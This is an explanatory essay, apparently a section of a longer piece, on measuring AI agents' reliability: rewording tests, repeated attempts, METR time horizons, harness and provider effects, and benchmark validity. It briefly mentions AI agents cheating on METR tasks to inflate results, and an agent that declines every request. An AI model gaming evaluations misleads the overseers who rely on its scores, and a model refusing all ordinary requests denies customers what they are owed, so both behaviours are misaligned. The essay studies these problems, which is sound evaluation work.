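Suppose the shop rewords 1,000 old emails once each, and the agent pays different sums for the two wordings of 30 of them. At least one reply in each of those 30 pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 2,000 replies are wrong, a failure rate of at least 1.5%. That is too high for the vendor's claim if the rewordings resemble real mail. In general, if a share $v$ of pairs breaks a valid rule, the average failure rate over both versions is at least $v/2$.

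The method gives no upper limit on the failure rate. An agent that declines every request gives the same decision when a tester rewords an email, however often that decision is wrong. A tester can catch this fault by moving the purchase date outside the 30 days, because the agent still gives the same decision on both emails when the policy requires different ones.

### Wording or chance?

If the agent gets the original email right and the reworded one wrong, the new wording may not be the cause, since the agent might also have failed on a second attempt at the original. The tester therefore needs to run each version several times.

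If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on the original and $q$ on the variant, one attempt at each will end differently with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two attempts at the original end differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two at the variant with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression gives

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2 .$$

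For example, if the agent succeeds 90% of the time on the original and 70% on the variant, two attempts will have different outcomes 34% of the time when they are at different versions and, on average, 30% of the time when they are at the same version. A 20-point fall in the success rate therefore adds only four points of disagreement. A tester who wants to know whether a particular change does harm will usually learn more by comparing success rates.

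The subtraction is useful across many emails because the squared differences don't cancel out when a change makes some emails harder and others easier. Raj and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's sequence of actions. They measure how similar the sequences are within each version and between versions, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't count as an effect of the change.

They also propose a statistical test of whether an agent's outputs are perfectly consistent. But their similarity score has a maximum of 1 and can average exactly 1 only if outputs never differ, so a single pair of differing outputs already disproves perfect consistency. A buyer needs an estimate of how often the outputs differ.

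### How much does rewording change?

Ribeiro and colleagues formalised this kind of testing for language software in 2020 with CheckList. It includes invariance tests, in which a change to the input should not affect the answer, and tests in which a change should move the answer in a known direction. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic showed that changing the numbers in school mathematics problems, or adding an irrelevant clause, could change models' scores considerably.

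In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues published results for 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics, with random sampling switched off. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4.1, which has long been superseded. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to individual questions changed much more. In the worst case, 47% of the groups of equivalent questions received conflicting answers.

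Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because gains offset losses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across all wordings of each question, accuracy was 52.7%. Yet for about one question in six, that result differed from the one on the original wording, such as when a correct answer became a wrong one or a refusal.

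On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark on which GSM-Symbolic is based, rewording the problems mostly lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original problems but averaged 89.7% across all wordings. Some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions. The models may also have seen the original problems in training. Taking the most common answer across wordings brought GPT-4.1 back up to 93.6%, so it could solve most of the problems, but some wordings caused it to answer incorrectly.

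A system can use this by rewording a question itself, answering each version and comparing the answers. Faghih and colleagues found that this recovered part of the lost accuracy, though it multiplies the computation needed.

Small models can be much more sensitive to changes in their instructions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten models with one to eight billion parameters. They gave each model the same test items with four versions of the instructions, one of which included three worked examples. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy on the best and worst versions differed by 8.4 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and by 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large. Size didn't reliably predict how much a model's accuracy varied on any of the five benchmarks, but a comparison of only ten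 models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

The largest gap in the audit was on SST-2, where a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.6 points lower with its worst instructions than with its best. Its accuracy with the worst instructions was therefore below 9%, while guessing would score about 50%. A model that does so much worse than guessing is probably answering in a form that the grading program can't read, so the gap probably has little to do with understanding.

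Karmakar and Chatterjee showed such a grading failure on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. When they asked five models to reason before answering, average accuracy seemed to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. The grading program read only the first character of each reply, which was now usually the start of a sentence. A program that searched the same replies for the final answer scored them at 75.5%. A tester should therefore read some of the failed replies before blaming a model for a sudden collapse on one kind of variant.

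### Average, worst variant or every variant?

A tester who has tried several variants of each email can summarise the results in three ways. The first is the average success rate over all variants. The second is the success rate on the worst kind of variant, and the third is the share of emails that the agent gets right in every variant. Imagine three agents that answer 1,000 emails, each in five styles, and always give the same reply to the same text:

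| Agent | Average | Worst style | Right in every style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails on the same 20 emails in every style | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Fails on 100 emails when they contain typing errors, never otherwise | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails on a different 20 emails in each style | 98% | 98% | 90% |

The shop could give the first agent's 20 difficult emails to staff, if it can recognise them. It could run a spelling corrector on the second agent's emails before the agent reads them. For the third agent, the harness could rewrite each email in all five styles and follow the majority, which would always be right because the agent gets each email wrong in at most one style. The shop couldn't work out which of these to try from the average alone.

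If $p_{ij}$ is the success rate on email $i$ in style $j$, and there are $N$ emails and $m$ styles, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j p_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} .$$

The expression on the left is the strictest because it takes the worst style separately for each email. When an agent's replies to the same text vary, testers usually count only the emails on which every attempt at every variant succeeded. This is even stricter, because one chance failure is enough to exclude an email.

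Since each customer writes in only one style, the right summary for the vendor's claim of 99% is the average success rate across styles, weighted by each style's share of real mail. The worst style matters if the same people always write that way. For example, an agent that does well on everyone else's emails could still repeatedly fail customers writing in a second language.

The share of cases an agent gets right in every variant is good for finding instability, but it falls as variants are added. An agent with an independent 99% chance on each variant gets all of five right 95% of the time, but all of 20 right only 82% of the time. Faulty variants lower the score further. If 5% of rewordings accidentally change the right answer and are still graded against the original one, about 23% of cases with five rewordings have at least one faulty version, so a perfect agent would score about 77%.

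Chance also makes the worst of many variants look worse than it is, just as it makes the best of many agents look better than it is. The tester should therefore test the kind that seemed worst again on new emails.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google released a benchmark that combines variants with repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, which form 136 families of four closely related prompts, some with text only and others with images. In one, the model sees a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

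The developers started from failures shared on social media and wrote new questions for each basic skill involved. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a strong model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question in the benchmark became the basis for a family of four.

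The main score, called family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all four sampled attempts right on each of the four prompts. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. All five reached 100% on the corresponding measure of succeeding at least once. The weakest models also did well on that measure, but the lowest family score among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare was 18.6%.

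It is tempting to work backwards from 92.4% to the success rate of a single attempt. If all 16 attempts were independent, a model would need to succeed in about 99.5% of them, because

$$0.995^{16} = 92.3\% .$$

None of the five best models did better than about 98%. If each attempt had an independent 98% chance of success, 16 attempts would all succeed only 72% of the time. The leading model did much better than 72% because its errors were concentrated in a few families.

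Suppose this model was right in 98% of single attempts. The 2% that failed were all in 7.6% of the families, so families with any failure averaged about four failures in 16 attempts. If failures were independent, about 28% of families would have at least one, and these would usually have only one. We would expect failures to cluster if the prompts in a family depend on the same skill. For example, a model that can't identify which letters are blue will probably do poorly on every question about the sign.

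A model that always fails on one of four prompts and always succeeds on the other three gets the same family score as a model that fails a quarter of the time on all four. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the results for each prompt, as with repeated attempts at a single email.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions in text and symbols. A shop whose customers email photographs of damaged kettles should therefore test those emails separately, even if the agent handles written descriptions almost perfectly.

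The scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions in general, because the developers kept only questions that had already caused an error. Some of those errors may have been bad luck. Even if all five models on the selection panel had a 99% success rate on a question, they would have an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 attempts between them. In other ways the exam is easier than office work, since each question requires only one answer and the models use no tools.

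The questions in Google's exam will also change. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months, and invites people to submit, by 15 December, everyday questions that models still get wrong. New questions chosen this way will keep the exam difficult but make scores harder to compare over time. A later model that scores 90% on the new set may be more reliable than one that scored 92.4% on the old set.

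### Changes to the test setup

The rest of the system can vary too, not just the case or its instructions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that four common software packages for running benchmarks used different prompts and temperatures for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. With so few questions, chance could explain part of that range if each configuration ran once.

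The harness made a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software. Changing it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both models are now old, but the ranking of the strongest models in ShellBench also depended on the harness.

The biggest differences came from the providers, the companies that run models for customers. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, through 15 providers. It scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some and less than 40% through others. Providers had cut replies short, returned empty ones, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or passed on settings incorrectly. These faults tended to affect new models more than established ones, so scores from the first days after a release deserve extra caution.

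A vendor could test the refund agent through one provider and then run it through a cheaper one without changing the model, the harness or the instructions. The claim about the agent should therefore specify the provider and the settings too. If the vendor wants to be free to change providers, it has to test the agent through each one it might use.

### Choosing variants for the shop

The possible variants are unlimited, so the shop should start with the ones it already encounters. A sample of last year's emails would show how many contain typing errors, photographs, forwarded messages or two requests at once, and the order system's logs would show how often lookups fail. Weighting the success rate on each variant by how often that variant occurs gives an estimate of the success rate in real use.

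The weights also show which problems deserve attention. Suppose lookups time out on one email in 200, and the agent gets 60% of those emails wrong. That causes 0.3 failures per 100 emails, nearly a third of the one failure per 100 that a 99% success rate allows. If a bizarre wording occurs once in 100,000 emails, even an agent that always fails on it lowers its success rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

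A high average can hide a group on which the agent does much worse. If 4% of the mail comes from people writing in a second language, and the agent succeeds on 85% of their emails and 99.6% of the rest, its overall success rate is 99.0%. A random test of 299 emails would include about 12 from this group. On average, the agent would fail on about two of those 12 and one of the other emails, which is too few errors to establish a pattern. Like disputed refunds, this group needs extra test emails and its own success rate.

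In ShellBench, agents did far worse on some tasks than their overall scores suggest. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases and, in another task, recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

Weak groups are harder to find when they depend on a combination of features. An agent may handle gift cards and forwarded emails well but fail on a forwarded email about a gift card. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. Engineers often test only the four combinations of each pair of features instead of all 1,024, which takes as few as six well-chosen emails. Six emails can catch a failure that happens every time two features appear together, but they can miss an occasional failure or one that requires three features.

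An AI system tends to succeed or fail on all variants of an email together, so the shop still needs new emails no matter how many variants it creates. Similarly, the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam come from only 136 families.

### Are artificial variants unfair?

A vendor may object that real customers don't write like testers who are trying to confuse an agent. This is a reasonable objection to tests that insert random web addresses into instructions, and to any benchmark that keeps only questions that models got wrong. A person who gets a strange answer in a chat can also rephrase the question, but most tests score only the first answer.

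Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, expect real users' messier questions to cause at least as much inconsistency as their own rewordings, because they screened each rewording to make sure it meant the same as the original. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on real users' questions. Some of GPT-4.1 mini's rewordings may also be stranger than anything a customer would write.

The shop can use old emails to check this for its own agent. It can group emails that make the same request under the same conditions, such as the return of an unopened item within 30 days, and measure how often the agent's decisions differ within a group. It can then artificially reword some of these emails and compare the results. If the agent fails on 1% of the real emails and 5% of the reworded ones, the vendor is right that the artificial test overstates the problem.

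Some customers, however, will keep rewording an invalid request until the agent approves it. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly approved, a customer who tries ten has an 18% chance of getting the money. Once customers start sharing a successful wording online, the shop can't use last year's mail to predict how often it will receive that wording. For invalid requests, the shop should therefore check the agent's performance on the worst wording it can find as well as its average performance.

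## Does the success rate hold as tasks get longer?

A high success rate on short tasks is weak evidence about long ones. A clerk can answer a refund request in a few minutes, but might need a day to work out why last month's refunds don't match the shop's bank statement. The longer job has many steps that depend on earlier ones. If an agent needs 50 correct steps for this job and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has only a 60.5% chance of finishing without a mistake.

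### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known measurements of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Time horizons are measured by how long a skilled person needs for a task. AI agents are usually much faster on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

METR measures how long tasks take by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. It estimates the length of tasks that have no successful human attempt. The agent attempts each task about six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program grades the results. Reviewers check suspicious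 runs for cheating, which could otherwise lengthen the agent's horizon.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The predicted success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} ,$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, which is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. The same curve predicts 87% success on half-hour tasks and 40% on tasks that take a person 24 hours.

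The 80% horizon is read from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it isn't a direct count of successes on tasks of about that length. METR acknowledges that doing better on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it makes the whole curve shallower.

A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. Answering a hundred refund emails is a hundred short tasks, because the shop could split them among a hundred agents. Finding the error in the shop's accounts is closer to what METR means by a long task, since each discovery affects where to look next.

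### Half the tasks or half the attempts?

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the agent always succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks and always fails on the other half, or that it has an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, fell in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success depended only on task length, six attempts would all have had the same result on fewer than one task in ten. Like GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, GPT-5 would therefore gain less from retries than its average success rate suggests.

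### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human time, and that one failure ruins the result. If the failure rate is $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

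$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/H} ,$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon. Each additional $H$ minutes halves the success rate, just as radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. Setting $S(t)$ equal to a required success rate $p$ gives

$$t_p = H \, \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2} .$$

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would complete only seven-minute tasks 99% of the time. But halving the failure rate would double every horizon, so a small improvement on each step can make much longer tasks possible.

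The 80% horizons give a way to test the model. For two of OpenAI's models, o3 and GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes both of METR's horizons. The table compares the model's prediction with METR's estimates:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
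| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 231 min | about 70 min |

The first three rows come from an older set of tasks. METR later found that its calculation had made the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons. The last row uses the corrected calculation on the newer set, and its prediction is still more than three times too long.

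The prediction is too long for all four models, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single miss, even though the models were tested on many of the same tasks. Chance could explain the miss for Claude Opus 4.5 alone. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for its 50% horizon, and at the lower end the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, not far from 27.

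### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 40-hour half-life on half the tasks at every length, and a 40-minute half-life on the other half. Ord's model then holds exactly for each kind of task. But across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is 174 minutes and the 80% horizon is 29 minutes, whereas a single failure rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 56 minutes. The agent soon starts failing the hard tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon, but it keeps succeeding at the easy ones, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

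OpenAI's figures for its own research work also fit this explanation. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, which would give only about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant failure rate would give about 5%.

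The kind of work affected success more than this doubling of length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training but only 25% when writing code to run models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assign long tasks only when those tasks look manageable, the success rate will seem to fall less with length than it really does.

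Failures on very easy tasks also shorten the 80% horizon. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from the new 50% horizon, so most of the discrepancy between the predicted and estimated 80% horizons disappears. Occasional failures on easy tasks may have little to do with length, but they can distort the estimates for much longer tasks.

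Another possible cause is that agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If the shop's accounting agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing nine out of ten errors raises its chance of getting through 50 steps from 60.5% to 95.1%. But a fixed repair rate lengthens all horizons by the same factor, so it can't explain why the 80% horizon is so short compared with the 50% horizon. Repairs could help explain that gap only if agents catch a larger share of their errors on long tasks, for example because a large programming job comes with more tests.

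People can add some of this correction by dividing a job into stages. An agent with a half-life of eight hours completes an eight-hour job correctly half the time, and a second attempt after a failure raises the total to 75%. If someone instead checks the work after each hour's worth of the job and lets the agent redo each failed stage once, it finishes correctly about 95% of the time. The 95% figure requires checks that catch every error, and dividing the job won't help if the agent always fails at one of the stages.

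Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) separated this effect from differences in difficulty by making every step alike. Models were given the plan and all the facts, and had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. Inserting more wrong answers into the record of earlier steps led to more mistakes on later ones. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned before answering.

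If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the failure rate rises during a task, and the 80% horizon moves closer to the 50% horizon. For example, if the failure rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the 80% horizon is 0.57 times the 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 times for a constant failure rate. METR's ratios are well below 0.32, so this effect can't be the main reason for the shape of its curves. It may still exist within individual tasks, but METR's curves compare final results on different tasks, which don't show when in an attempt things went wrong.

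### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. That is close to the 299 cases the zero-failure rule requires, and more than METR's whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If faulty instructions or grading made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

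Extrapolating from the 50% and 80% horizons doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon, because the result depends heavily on the curve used. For Claude Opus 4.5, the logistic curve through both points gives a 99% horizon of 7 seconds. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, gives under 3 seconds. Ord's model, which uses only the 50% point, gives about 4 minutes. The logistic and Weibull curves did about equally well when METR tested how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the calculation.

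This uncertainty matters to a shop whose vendor advertises a 12-hour horizon for the model in its refund agent. On two-minute tasks, Ord's model would give Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 99.8%, while METR's curve gives 97%. The vendor's claim of 99% lies between the two, so the shop still has to test the agent on short refund emails. The vendor can't infer the agent's success rate on those emails from a long horizon on software tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

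### The longest horizons

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite contains few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long people would need for them more often than for shorter ones.

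The upper end of the interval is so high because a tester needs enough tasks on both sides of a 50% point to locate it precisely. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends on extending the curve to more than twice that length.

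In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on such measurements. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of a little over 5 hours, which is a better fit than for either Opus model. But 16 hours is only a lower bound, and a longer 50% horizon would make the fit worse.

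METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents results on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

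Longer tasks should help locate the horizons of strong models, but timing people on them costs more, and estimates of how long they take are imprecise. METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

### Disputes over human times and the choice of tasks

Errors in the human times can make the estimated horizon too long or too short. Some of the longest tasks probably look longer than they are, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR suggests that correcting for this could shorten the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

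Counting people's failed attempts would lengthen METR's time horizons. METR sets a task's length by averaging only the times of people who succeeded, so an attempt that someone abandons after six hours doesn't add to it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In response to this kind of criticism, METR says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but it agrees that including the failures would increase the measured lengths.

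The growth of horizons over time is less sensitive to these choices. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10%. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of any one system's horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which is untested. That would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones and could change the doubling time.

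Equal proportional increases in a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly became more difficult for AI systems with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If a system succeeds about as often on 5-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, a few extra failures can also lower its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 5.

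Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the human times are an "exceedingly small, biased sample". METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic grading, mistakes seldom have consequences, and agents never have to work with others. Witkin acknowledges that METR itself lists these differences from real work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

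Most of the people METR timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR concedes that the best engineers would be faster still. It also says that it built only as many tasks as it needed to estimate the long-run trend, and that having so few has become a problem as models improve.

The people METR timed also came to each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Staff who know their own code may need far less time for the same work, so an agent's horizon measured against them would be shorter. Naam uses company data to estimate the 80% horizon on real work inside AI companies. The estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projecting METR's results to the newest models gives a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam notes that experts in a field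 may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than threefold.

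## Does success on one task show ability on neighbouring tasks?

Suppose the refund agent has passed its tests, and the shop now wants it to answer warranty claims too. A customer writes that a kettle bought 14 months ago no longer heats, and the agent must decide whether the shop owes a repair, a replacement or nothing. The refund tests contained no warranty claims. The shop may still expect the agent to do nearly as well, because the same customers write in about the same goods, but this expectation depends on an assumption about what the refund tests measured.

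### What changes between neighbouring tasks

Unlike a variant, a neighbouring task differs from the original in something that matters:

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Refunds for a shop that sells furniture instead of kitchen goods |
| Rules | Refunds under a policy that allows 14 days instead of 30 |
| Tools | Refunds that the agent enters through a website instead of a direct database connection |
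| Field of work | Checking suppliers' invoices |

Warranty claims change several of these at once. The customer describes a fault, the policy covers defects for two years but excludes damage the customer caused, and the agent has to look up serial numbers.

Two agents with the same refund score can perform very differently on warranty claims. Suppose both get 99% of refunds right, but one mainly checks whether the purchase is less than 30 days old, while the other reads whatever policy the shop supplies. Nearly all warranty claims arrive after 30 days. If 70% of them are valid, the agent that relies on the 30-day check will decline almost all of them and get only about 30% right.

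The refund test can't distinguish these agents, however many emails it contains, because a random sample of refund emails can only support an estimate of the success rate on refund emails. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the same point about exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should get about 95% right on another such sample, but expecting it to succeed at other tasks requires a further assumption.

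### Does the test measure the ability it names?

The vendor may reply that the refund test measures something broader, such as the ability to apply a shop's policies. Social scientists call an ability like this a construct, because nobody can measure it directly, as they can height. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct it is meant to measure.

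One way to check is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the refund test measures how well agents apply policies, agents that do well on it should also do well on exchanges and warranty claims. Their refund scores should be worse at predicting how well they write product descriptions.

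*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

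The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on them doesn't predict success on similar problems with larger numbers. The refund test could have the same weakness if the shop's orders rarely contain more than three items.

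A test can support a narrow claim about ability without supporting a broader one. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, to be generally valid for the mathematics it contains, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

The review covers only papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that many developers named an ability without showing that their test measured it.

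### Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

The best argument for expecting transfer is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI measured the correlation between how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that when one model outscores another on one benchmark, it also does so on the other about three times in four.

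Tests in one category agree with tests in another almost as well (0.68) as they agree with each other (0.79), so the benchmarks do little to distinguish the separate abilities they are labelled as measuring.

Factor analysis explains such correlations by assuming that a few hidden abilities influence many scores. With one hidden ability, the score of system $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij} ,$$

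where $\mu_j$ is the average score on the benchmark, $g_i$ is the system's general ability relative to the average, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly that ability affects this benchmark, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to this system on this benchmark, including chance. Psychologists developed the idea to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out, "general intelligence" in that tradition refers to the correlations between abilities and not simply to how many abilities someone has.

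Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The first such sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks such as using computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

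Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large shared component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world an agent would handle warranty claims well only if its developers had worked on something very similar. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

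Comparing models from different years also makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. Imagine six models:

| Year of release | Model | Refunds | Warranty claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | A | 40% | 50% |
| 2024 | B | 50% | 40% |
| 2025 | C | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | D | 70% | 60% |
| 2026 | E | 80% | 90% |
| 2026 | F | 90% | 80% |

Across all six models, the correlation between performance on refunds and on warranty claims is 0.83. But in every year, the model that is better at refunds is worse at warranty claims, so the correlation would mislead a shop choosing between E and F in 2026. Epoch AI itself warns that correlations can be high because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

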